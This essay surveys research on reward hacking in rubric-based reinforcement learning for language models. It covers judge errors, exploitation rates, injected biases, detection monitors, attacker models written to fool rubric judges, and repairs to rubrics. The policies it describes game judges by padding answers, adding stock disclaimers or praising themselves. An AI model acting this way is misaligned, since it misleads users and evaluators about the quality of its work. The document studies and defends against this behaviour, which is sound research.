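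When a benchmark only compares finished models, such faults add some error to each score. In training, the policy writes thousands of answers and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned points, deserved or not, so an occasional error can become a habit. Researchers call this reward hacking. The training score goes up while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse, and this can happen without any intent to cheat. A stronger judge would stop crediting the vague remark about chest symptoms, but it would still have no basis for deducting points for the aspirin claims.

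### Counting undeserved credit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured judge errors and rubric gaps separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. They used model-written rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and an otherwise identical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate open model from OpenAI.

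A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the policy's answers against the same criteria but had no part in the training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of criteria in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Let $N_c$ be 1 if the judge marks criterion $c$ as met now but didn't at the previous check, and let $J_c$ be 1 if all three panel members say it isn't met. With $w_c$ as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

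$$\frac{\sum_c w_c N_c J_c}{\sum_c w_c N_c}.$$

If the policy has gained credit for criteria worth 100 points since the last check, and the whole panel rejects 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 65% rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that the panel rejected most of what the policy had earned. Part of the rise may also come from verdicts on borderline criteria, which flip between checks even when the policy hardly changes. Once real progress slows, these flips make up a larger share of the new credit.

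GPT-4o-mini's score for the medical policy rose until the end of training or very near it, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. When GPT-4.1 graded 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the policy's score also rose and then fell, going from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and losing about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had much the same rise in the exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini.

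*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on HealthBench Hard. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness would have lowered Claude's curve without changing its shape. Measured against Claude's grades, almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors favored the trained model. Claude cost 20 times as much, which helps explain why developers still train with cheaper judges.

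The lower rates under GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel members' macro F1 scores were between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B's was 80, and GPT-4o-mini's was 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so when the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, the main reason to side with the panel is that three models outnumber one. The experts had also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which hadn't trained against a judge's weaknesses.

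### Three kinds of false credit

To find out how the training judges went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described each failure in one sentence, leaving out the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into types. The examples below illustrate those types.

| Type | Share | Example of a criterion | What the judge accepts |
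|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the dose and how often to take it | The dose alone |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | Advises stopping the drug and explains why | "Stop taking it", with no reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | A remark that blood volume rises |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types made up nearly the same shares of it for both judges. Those shares also stayed nearly constant through training, so the policy seems to have produced more of the same errors rather than new kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect basic limits of checking rubrics rather than one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but both judges came from OpenAI and could share weaknesses.

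Their judges graded a whole rubric in one call. This does not seem to be the main cause of the errors, because grading one criterion at a time changed agreement with the medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues, however, found that judges lose accuracy on long coding records when they handle several criteria at once. A rubric author could prevent some of the compound errors by splitting the criterion into one for the dose and one for the frequency. But the policy would then earn points for giving the dose without the frequency, and the author may have joined the two to avoid that.

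### Credit for content that isn't there

Judges sometimes give credit to replies that contain none of what the criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this "Vacuous Credit". In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply notes that guidelines differ between regions but asks no questions and gives no schedule, and the judge still marks the criterion as met.

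To test how common this is, they had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit. It removed everything that met the target criterion and left the generic statements in place. As a control, it removed the generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then graded the edited answers.

| Judge | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without the generic statements |
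|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the original awards may have been undeserved, and GPT-5.5 may have missed a few phrases that still met the criterion. Even so, removing what a criterion requires should lower the award rate by far more than 11 or 25 points relative to the control. GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer judge than GPT-4o-mini, did better but still poorly.

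One such award can change the training signal from a whole group of answers. In the earlier training example with four replies about chest tightness, Answer D only used plain language, so it had an advantage of -1.07. If the judge wrongly credits it with the emergency warning, it gains 8 points and ties with Answer C, the best of the four, and its advantage rises to +0.78. The error also lowers Answer B's advantage from +0.36 to -0.26, although B's own score stays the same.

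Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge score each criterion three times, from 0 to 1. Satisfaction measures whether the reply fulfills the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is there at all, and support whether the evidence backs it up. A criterion earns only as much as its weakest score allows:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support}).$$

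The stent reply should get 0 for coverage, and the other two scores can't make up for it. A reply that gives the wrong dose passes on coverage but fails on satisfaction. The same judge assigns all three scores, so the method depends on the judge detecting an omission when asked about it directly.

The program also applies two rules to the whole reply. It caps the score at a rating of how well the evidence supports the reply's claims overall, then multiplies the result by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the reply's lowest rating for relevance, coherence or concision. A reply with $Q=0$ therefore keeps half its score. These rules would penalize the aspirin claims even if the rubric didn't mention them, by an amount that Fan and Yoon chose.

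The method also adapts the rubric during training. It gives somewhat more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep an optional item from outranking an essential one. It also rewrites ambiguous criteria, and changed 45% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria used in training. A revision had to improve agreement with reference verdicts on other answers and pass a check that the criterion's meaning hadn't changed. GPT-5.4-mini proposed the revisions, supplied the reference verdicts and checked the meaning, in separate calls, so no human confirmed that the new wording still expressed what the physicians wanted.

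On HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without MetaRubric's changes to the rubric. Removing the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered its score by 1.2 points, but with one training run per setting, a difference that small could be chance. The evidence for the problem is therefore stronger than the evidence that MetaRubric fixes it.

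### Adding a known bias to the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows in advance which of them a policy will exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding one themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and another checks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

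$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features were particular words, a particular format, friendly or blessing phrases, and praise for the answer itself. On HealthBench, for example, the rewarded wording was a closing such as "feel free to ask".

They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with one feature per run. They dated the start of exploitation to the step when the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

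| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in an answer with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in a worse answer. Within each dataset, the policy exploited the bias sooner when the ratio was higher.

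A likely reason is that training for quality increases whatever features good answers share. If good answers often end with a friendly phrase, the policy writes more such endings as it improves, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so training for quality initially made it rarer and left the bonus fewer examples to reinforce. Three features per dataset are too few to prove this explanation. If it is correct, the biases a policy learns first are the ones that look most like good practice, and an auditor who reads the answers may mistake them for improvement.

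In two settings, friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the special format on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in their datasets for the policy to discover in the time available.

A bonus discovered late was not necessarily less harmful. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the clean reward. It scored 44.4 when the reward included a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with a bonus for friendly phrases, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise, well below its starting score. The bonus was worth half of the quality scale, which is probably far more than most real biases. But because only the bonus differed between the runs, the comparison does show that it caused the lower scores.

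### Warning signs during training

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign within the policy. They had it write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then computed how probable it would find the same answers without the rubric. Write $\ell^{\text{with}}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}$ for the average log-probability per token in each case. The self-internalization gap is the average of

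$$\ell^{\text{without}} - \ell^{\text{with}}.$$

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like its responses with it. In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97). Under GPT-4o-mini, it stopped improving midway through training, at about the same time as the panel's score.

In the same experiment, before any training, the panel gave the model 0.75 on the medical prompts when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the no-rubric score above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it couldn't predict which items a rubric author would ask for. Much of what training teaches may therefore be how to predict those items.

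Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that searches training logs for hacking. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean score. The better version of the agent found the start of exploitation in all six CHERRL runs, with errors totaling 120 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each sampled step separately missed three of the six.

The self-internalization gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it measures how far the policy has absorbed that rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving to the end, although the trained policy's answers had become worse by another standard.

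### When the rubric leaves something out

That other standard came from the same three panel models. Mahmoud and colleagues showed them the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts and those of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

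| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

A better training judge helped but didn't solve the problem. Across all four runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

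Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the kind of criteria the rubrics use. A presence-based criterion rewards an answer for containing something, and an absence-based criterion checks it for errors or for content it shouldn't have. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria into these types, presence-based ones held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. Listing facts that a good answer might mention is easy, but nobody can list every way an answer could be wrong, rambling or overconfident. Education researchers have long complained about what lists of criteria leave out, but students don't get thousands of attempts at the same list, as a model does in training.

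The gains from training went mostly to criteria that an answer can meet by adding something.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
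| Avoiding something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers rose the most. A stock sentence telling the user to consult a healthcare provider can meet a criterion for safety disclaimers even if the rest of the reply doesn't address the danger. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of its weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. When the same policy answered HealthBench questions, the judges without a rubric still preferred the original model, but less strongly. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points, conciseness by 1.38 and factual correctness by 0.42, while completeness rose by 0.84.

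Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder result to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That can't explain the quality ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's criteria and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric. The questions are a more likely explanation. On HealthBench's conversations the policy's answers grew to only 3,444 characters, so they contained less padding for the judges to dislike. The study did not measure the effect of training on HealthBench's own mix of criteria.

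### Judges without a rubric still have standards

The judges that preferred the original model had instructions that named five qualities, two of which, conciseness and relevance, count against extra material. For factual correctness, the scale was 7 for no detectable errors, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. Judges were also supposed to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that was fully accurate.

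Counting errors this way puts long answers at a disadvantage. An answer with 30 claims and three errors scores below one with 10 claims and one error, though a tenth of the claims are false in both. The policy's answers seem to have followed a similar pattern. When they met more presence-based criteria on a given prompt, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A patient who might act on any one claim has good reason to care about the number of errors, while a physician who wants a full list of possibilities to check may care more about the proportion.

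So the 78.4% reflects a disagreement between two standards, one of which the researchers wrote. No physicians or patients compared the answers, but I still expect most patients to side with the judges, because few people want an answer that is nearly three times as long and has more mistakes.

The choice of judge can matter even more than the instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B in which two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 94%. The judges disagreed about whether training on science rubrics had improved the model, with DeepSeek preferring the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%.

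### Length, or the way the points add up

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once and say that their evidence on the cause is correlational. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) nevertheless classifies their result as "verbosity exploitation". *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests that explanation against an alternative, compensatory scoring, in which easy points make up for a serious omission.

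The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts, changing one feature of the training at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results on two sets of HealthBench criteria, both written by physicians. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which the training didn't use.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
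|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary: add the points for each criterion | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Ordinary, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Ordinary training raised one score based on physician-written criteria and halved the other. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

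Shortening the answers recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, while grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of it. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may do some harm, but it can't be the whole cause. A fuller version of the grouping method also voids a group if the reply commits a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Its answers were longer than the shortened ones, at about 9,800 characters, but scored 36.8 on appropriateness.

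The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the ordinary reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy that replaces the advice with the name of a test therefore earns a higher reward.

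*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to adding up points, since one criterion among thirty has little influence on the total. Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests that judge error may also contribute, because the judge may have kept crediting the advice after it was gone. Judge error probably affects the appropriateness scores too. A judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained policy's answer while DeepSeek failed it on nearly half of the consensus criteria, compared with about a quarter before training.

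The damage also varied by subject. Appropriateness, measured with criteria suited to each field, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Science rubrics often ask for a derivation, which a policy can't provide just by mentioning the right term. In 195 of 300 science answers, adding a name left the reward unchanged. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement in writing.

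## What corrections can change

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the appropriateness that the medical policy had lost in ordinary training. Developers can also rewrite the criteria, correct or combine the judges, or keep changing the rubric while the policy trains. These methods can fix faults that someone has defined and measured, but someone still has to decide what the corrected score should favor.

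### Criteria from a guideline

*GAPS* uses an AI agent, rather than individual physicians, to write criteria. Its makers, at Peking University People's Hospital and Ant Group, started from an American guideline on non-small cell lung cancer from the NCCN, an alliance of cancer centers. Their software organized the guideline and related evidence into a tree of headings and a network of linked medical facts, then wrote questions from both. For each question, the agent specified the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome, then searched the evidence. It then wrote a full answer and extracted criteria with citations. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

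The criteria come in tiers. Some cover what an answer must, should or might usefully include, and others describe errors, from near misses to catastrophic ones. One catastrophic error fails the whole answer, so thoroughness can't make up for a dangerous recommendation.

*GAPS* reports 90% agreement with clinicians' judgment and a kappa of 0.77. GPT-5 scored 0.72 on factual recall questions but 0.45 on questions where the evidence is sparse or conflicting. Claude Opus 4 committed 3.3% of the catastrophic errors listed for the factual questions and 25% of those listed for the hardest ones. But the sample has only seven of the hardest questions, with about 16 such errors listed in total, so the 25% represents roughly four mistakes.

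The guideline's committee now decides, for example, how much extra survival justifies a harsher treatment. That is probably an improvement on one physician's habits, because a committee has to justify its decisions with published evidence. But the researchers chose an American guideline for a benchmark built in Beijing, and the AI agent decided whether an item was essential or just nice to have. On the hardest questions, where a patient would most want an experienced physician to have written the criteria, the evidence only partly supports an answer, so the agent had to fill in the rest.

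### Auditing and editing a rubric

PReMISE, a method Roy and colleagues developed at Amazon, can write a general-purpose rubric from pairs of answers in which people have picked a favorite. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differ, and the software then merges similar criteria across pairs. On one dataset, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 20.

PReMISE can also audit any rubric, whoever wrote it, with four tests.

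| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Structure | Whether each criterion covers one behavior, is consistent and clear in scope, and gives a judge something concrete to look for |
| Reliability | Whether judges agree with each other, repeat their own verdicts, and score the same way after a rewording |
| Preference fit | Whether the rubric applies to the prompts and helps a judge predict which answer people chose |
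| Robustness | Whether a bad answer written to exploit a criterion gets a high score |

For the robustness test, an attacker model reads a criterion and writes replies meant to score well on it while violating its intent. The judge scores them. A verifier model, which sees neither the attacker's strategy nor the score, then decides whether each high-scoring reply is genuine. With $N$ attempts, a threshold $\tau$ for a high score, and $V_i$ equal to 1 if the verifier calls reply $i$ an exploit, the rate at which the judge is fooled is

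$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(p_i,x_i;r)\ge\tau\big]\,V_i.$$

Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods, including their own, and none ranked first on every measure. AgentEval's rubric produced the most agreement between judges, while Auto-Rubric's was the hardest to exploit, with an exploitation rate of 30%. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a rubric is safe to train on, since the same exploit may work on all of them.

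The audit leads to two repairs. The first removes criteria that distinguish between answers but don't predict which one people preferred. For example, many pairs of answers differ in length, but people may prefer the longer one only about half the time. Removing such criteria raised judges' accuracy at predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%, about the same as the best rival method.

The second repair uses a model to propose edits to a criterion's text, based on examples of the criterion's failures. An edit might add a clause on what not to reward, cap the score, or split the criterion in two. For example, the chest-tightness rubric might gain the words "give no credit for a general remark that some symptoms are serious". PReMISE accepts an edit only if it makes the criterion harder to exploit without lowering reliability by more than a set amount. These edits cut the fooling rate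 from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. More than a third of attempts still succeed, and a policy makes many attempts during training.

The first repair treats the choices of the people in the dataset as correct. If they liked confident diagnoses, it would remove a criterion that penalizes false certainty. The second relies on a model's interpretation of what each criterion was meant to achieve. A hospital could run the first repair on its own patients' choices, which would give patients some influence over the criteria without asking them to write any. The hospital would then have to protect medical criteria that patients can't easily check from being removed.

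### Correcting one judge

Editing a rubric may do little if the judge model has its own preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of reducing bias in five judge models, in experiments run in 2025. In one test, the judges chose between two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and bold type. The bias score is the share of choices for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Bias toward whichever answer came first, which earlier researchers had worried about more, never exceeded 0.04.

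Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a fault. Soumik and a volunteer therefore judged 30 of the pairs themselves, with the order of the two versions randomized. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with the stronger bias. Two people is a very small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of pairs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these judges favor formatting more than readers do.

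The next table gives each judge's agreement with people's verdicts on 400 pairs of answers to general questions. The last column gives the results when the judge reasons step by step, uses a five-part rubric, and compares each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, the pair is recorded as a tie.

| Judge | No correction | Reasoning only | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
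| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The rubric alone changed agreement with people by about two points at most. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its formatting bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered that bias to 0.49 but raised agreement less. So a judge can agree with people more often overall and still have a bias they don't share.

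Calling a tie when the order of the answers changes the verdict can also lower accuracy. On 200 trickier pairs, in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, this correction by itself lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because it often replaced a correct first verdict with a tie. Whether a mistaken tie is worse than a wrong winner depends on how the evaluator will use the result.

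### What a panel can't outvote

A panel combines verdicts from several judge models, preferably from different companies. To see what that achieves, write judge $k$'s score for an answer as

$$s_k = q + b + e_k,$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality, $b$ is a bias that all the judges share, and $e_k$ is the judge's own error. If the individual errors are unrelated and average zero, averaging over $K$ judges divides their variance by $K$. The shared bias $b$ stays exactly as it was, however many judges join.

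Majority voting can make a shared bias stronger. Suppose three judges each choose the formatted version of two equally good answers with probability $p = 0.85$, independently of each other. The majority chooses it with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.94.$$

A panel is still a good remedy for misread criteria. The leading judges tested on *RuVerBench* seldom made the same mistakes, so two of them would often outvote the third. Shared tastes are harder to deal with because they look like agreement. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compares a model's single-step analyses of documents with analyses from a longer procedure, which prompted the model to uncover assumptions, look for what was missing and challenge its own conclusions. The 758 documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy. Judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the open model GLM-5, all favored the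 longer procedure in every field.

Four human experts, who didn't know which version was which, disagreed. Two preferred the single-step analyses because they were more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the longer procedure for its depth, and one saw no real difference. Four experts are too few to establish what most would think, but a panel of those three judges would have produced a clear winner when these experts did not.

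A panel also needs a rule for handling disagreement, and adding more judges doesn't settle which rule to use. If two judges accept an emergency warning and the third rates it too weak, a majority vote gives full credit. A developer who fears missed heart attacks more than needless hospital visits might require all three to accept it.

### Criteria that change during training

A policy can try thousands of answers against a fixed rubric, so some developers add criteria as its answers change. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei and colleagues had a language model compare the current policy's answers with those of a reference model and write criteria for differences the rubric had missed. This improved results by up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) does something similar for a model that searches for information and writes research reports,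 adding criteria based on what the model has newly found.

This could catch the reply that gives a proper emergency warning and then makes three false claims about aspirin, but only if the model comparing the answers identifies the claims as false and rates them important enough for a criterion. MetaRubric, which rewrites ambiguous criteria during training, depends on a model in the same way. The rubric changes along with the policy, but the physicians who wrote the first version may never see the later ones.

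Dropout, a machine learning technique, leaves out random parts of a system at each training step. Applied to a rubric, it would hide some criteria each time so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them. This may discourage the policy from fixating on a few easy criteria. But if every criterion is equally likely to be hidden, the answers that earn the most points on average stay the same, and dropout can't add a missing criterion or correct a bad weight.

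The quality of model-written criteria affects training, though perhaps less than having criteria at all. *RubricArmor* (2026) used several methods to write rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot queries and trained three policies on them. Training on RubricArmor's own rubrics raised a small Qwen model's win rate on a general test of chatbot answers by 56% in relative terms. The best rival method came within 7% of that result. GPT-4.1 chose the winners, so the gains reflect its standards.

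### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

In September 2026, researchers at Meta proposed using expert writing to correct the rubric (Li, Jin and colleagues, *Aligning Autoresearch*). They removed one section, such as the abstract or the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Judge models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. The replacement scored higher every time under a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped to design.

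*on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some independent evidence that these judges were wrong, rather than right about some badly written published papers. Its author blindly ranked human paragraphs against versions a model had rewritten and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the judge model preferred it in 5%. This is one person's taste in prose, but the disagreement is very large.

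Li, Jin and colleagues assumed that the expert's section should win. They improved the general instruction that a model follows to write a rubric for each paper, rather than editing rubrics one at a time. They gave another model, Kimi-K2.6, the current instruction, the average gap between the scores of the human and machine sections, and the cases in which the machine's section had won. It proposed a revision to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit stopped it from simply adding requirements.

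This training used eight papers, and checking it used five more. On those five, the gap went from 4.2 in the machine's favor to 2.76 in the human's. Most of the change came from the machine's score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7 while the human's rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

The early rubrics were long lists of claims and results from the paper, so they rewarded a section that retold the whole paper and penalized an expert for leaving things out. They shared the weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics. The revised rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection, and keeping to the section's purpose.

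The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,244 missing sections. After the first round, they searched for a new rubric on which the model still fell short of human writing, trained it again, and kept a third rubric for testing. In the table, the human originals are set at 10, and GPT-5.6 is the judge.

| Writer | First rubric (trained on) | Second rubric (trained on) | Third rubric (test only) |
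|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Li, Jin and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained Qwen first. The third column is the fairest test because Qwen never trained on that rubric. Its score there rose by 1.2 points, tying it with Claude 5.5 Opus. That is a good result for a 27-billion-parameter model, especially on a rubric designed to expose its remaining faults. The second column is less encouraging because eight of the ten models tested outscored the human originals. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, this rubric no longer reliably scored human writing above model writing, as the method had built it to do.

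Results also varied with the kind of writing. The trained model's score for continuing a story rose from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than every other model tested. Its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect that the judge they used in training was too weak to recognize good encyclopedia writing.

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by saying "we've solved the AI slop problem". Slop is a popular term for poor machine writing. The human evidence for this claim is 38 comparisons, all made by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections written for their own papers, and in 19 of 20 comparisons of stories.

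Those results are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, a score of 16 to 2 or better would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The comparisons were also blind, but the readers had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version. Nobody reported asking people to compare it with the expert originals, the standard it was meant to approach.

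The method shifts the value judgment to the choice of experts. For stories, the researchers picked authors with credentials such as Pulitzer and Nobel prizes, and for Wikipedia, they picked articles that its editors had marked as good or featured. They then treated any win for the machine as an error in the rubric, so the method could never show that the machine had written the better section.

That assumption is reasonable for novels by prizewinners but would be much more contentious in medicine. On HealthBench Professional, ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored the physicians' own replies. Meta's procedure would count that result as a fault and require revising the criteria until the physicians won. The revision might remove a bias toward long, exhaustive replies, but it might also remove criteria for warnings that busy physicians often forget to give.

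### Five values in place of style rules

OpenAI has moved toward broader guidance in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. The version of October 29, 2026 is organized around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI described an earlier version as setting a warm and empathetic default tone and giving advice on things like bullet points and code snippets.

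Roy and colleagues count documents like the Spec among the rubrics that apply across many prompts. Although the Spec isn't a scoring rubric, a developer can have a judge model grade answers against it. Style rules are easy to grade because a judge can see, for example, whether a reply uses bullet points. Newsroom America summarizes care as considering the situation of anyone affected, respecting relevant social and professional norms, and producing dependable work. This summary combines three requirements that each need interpreting, so it would do badly on PReMISE's structure test.

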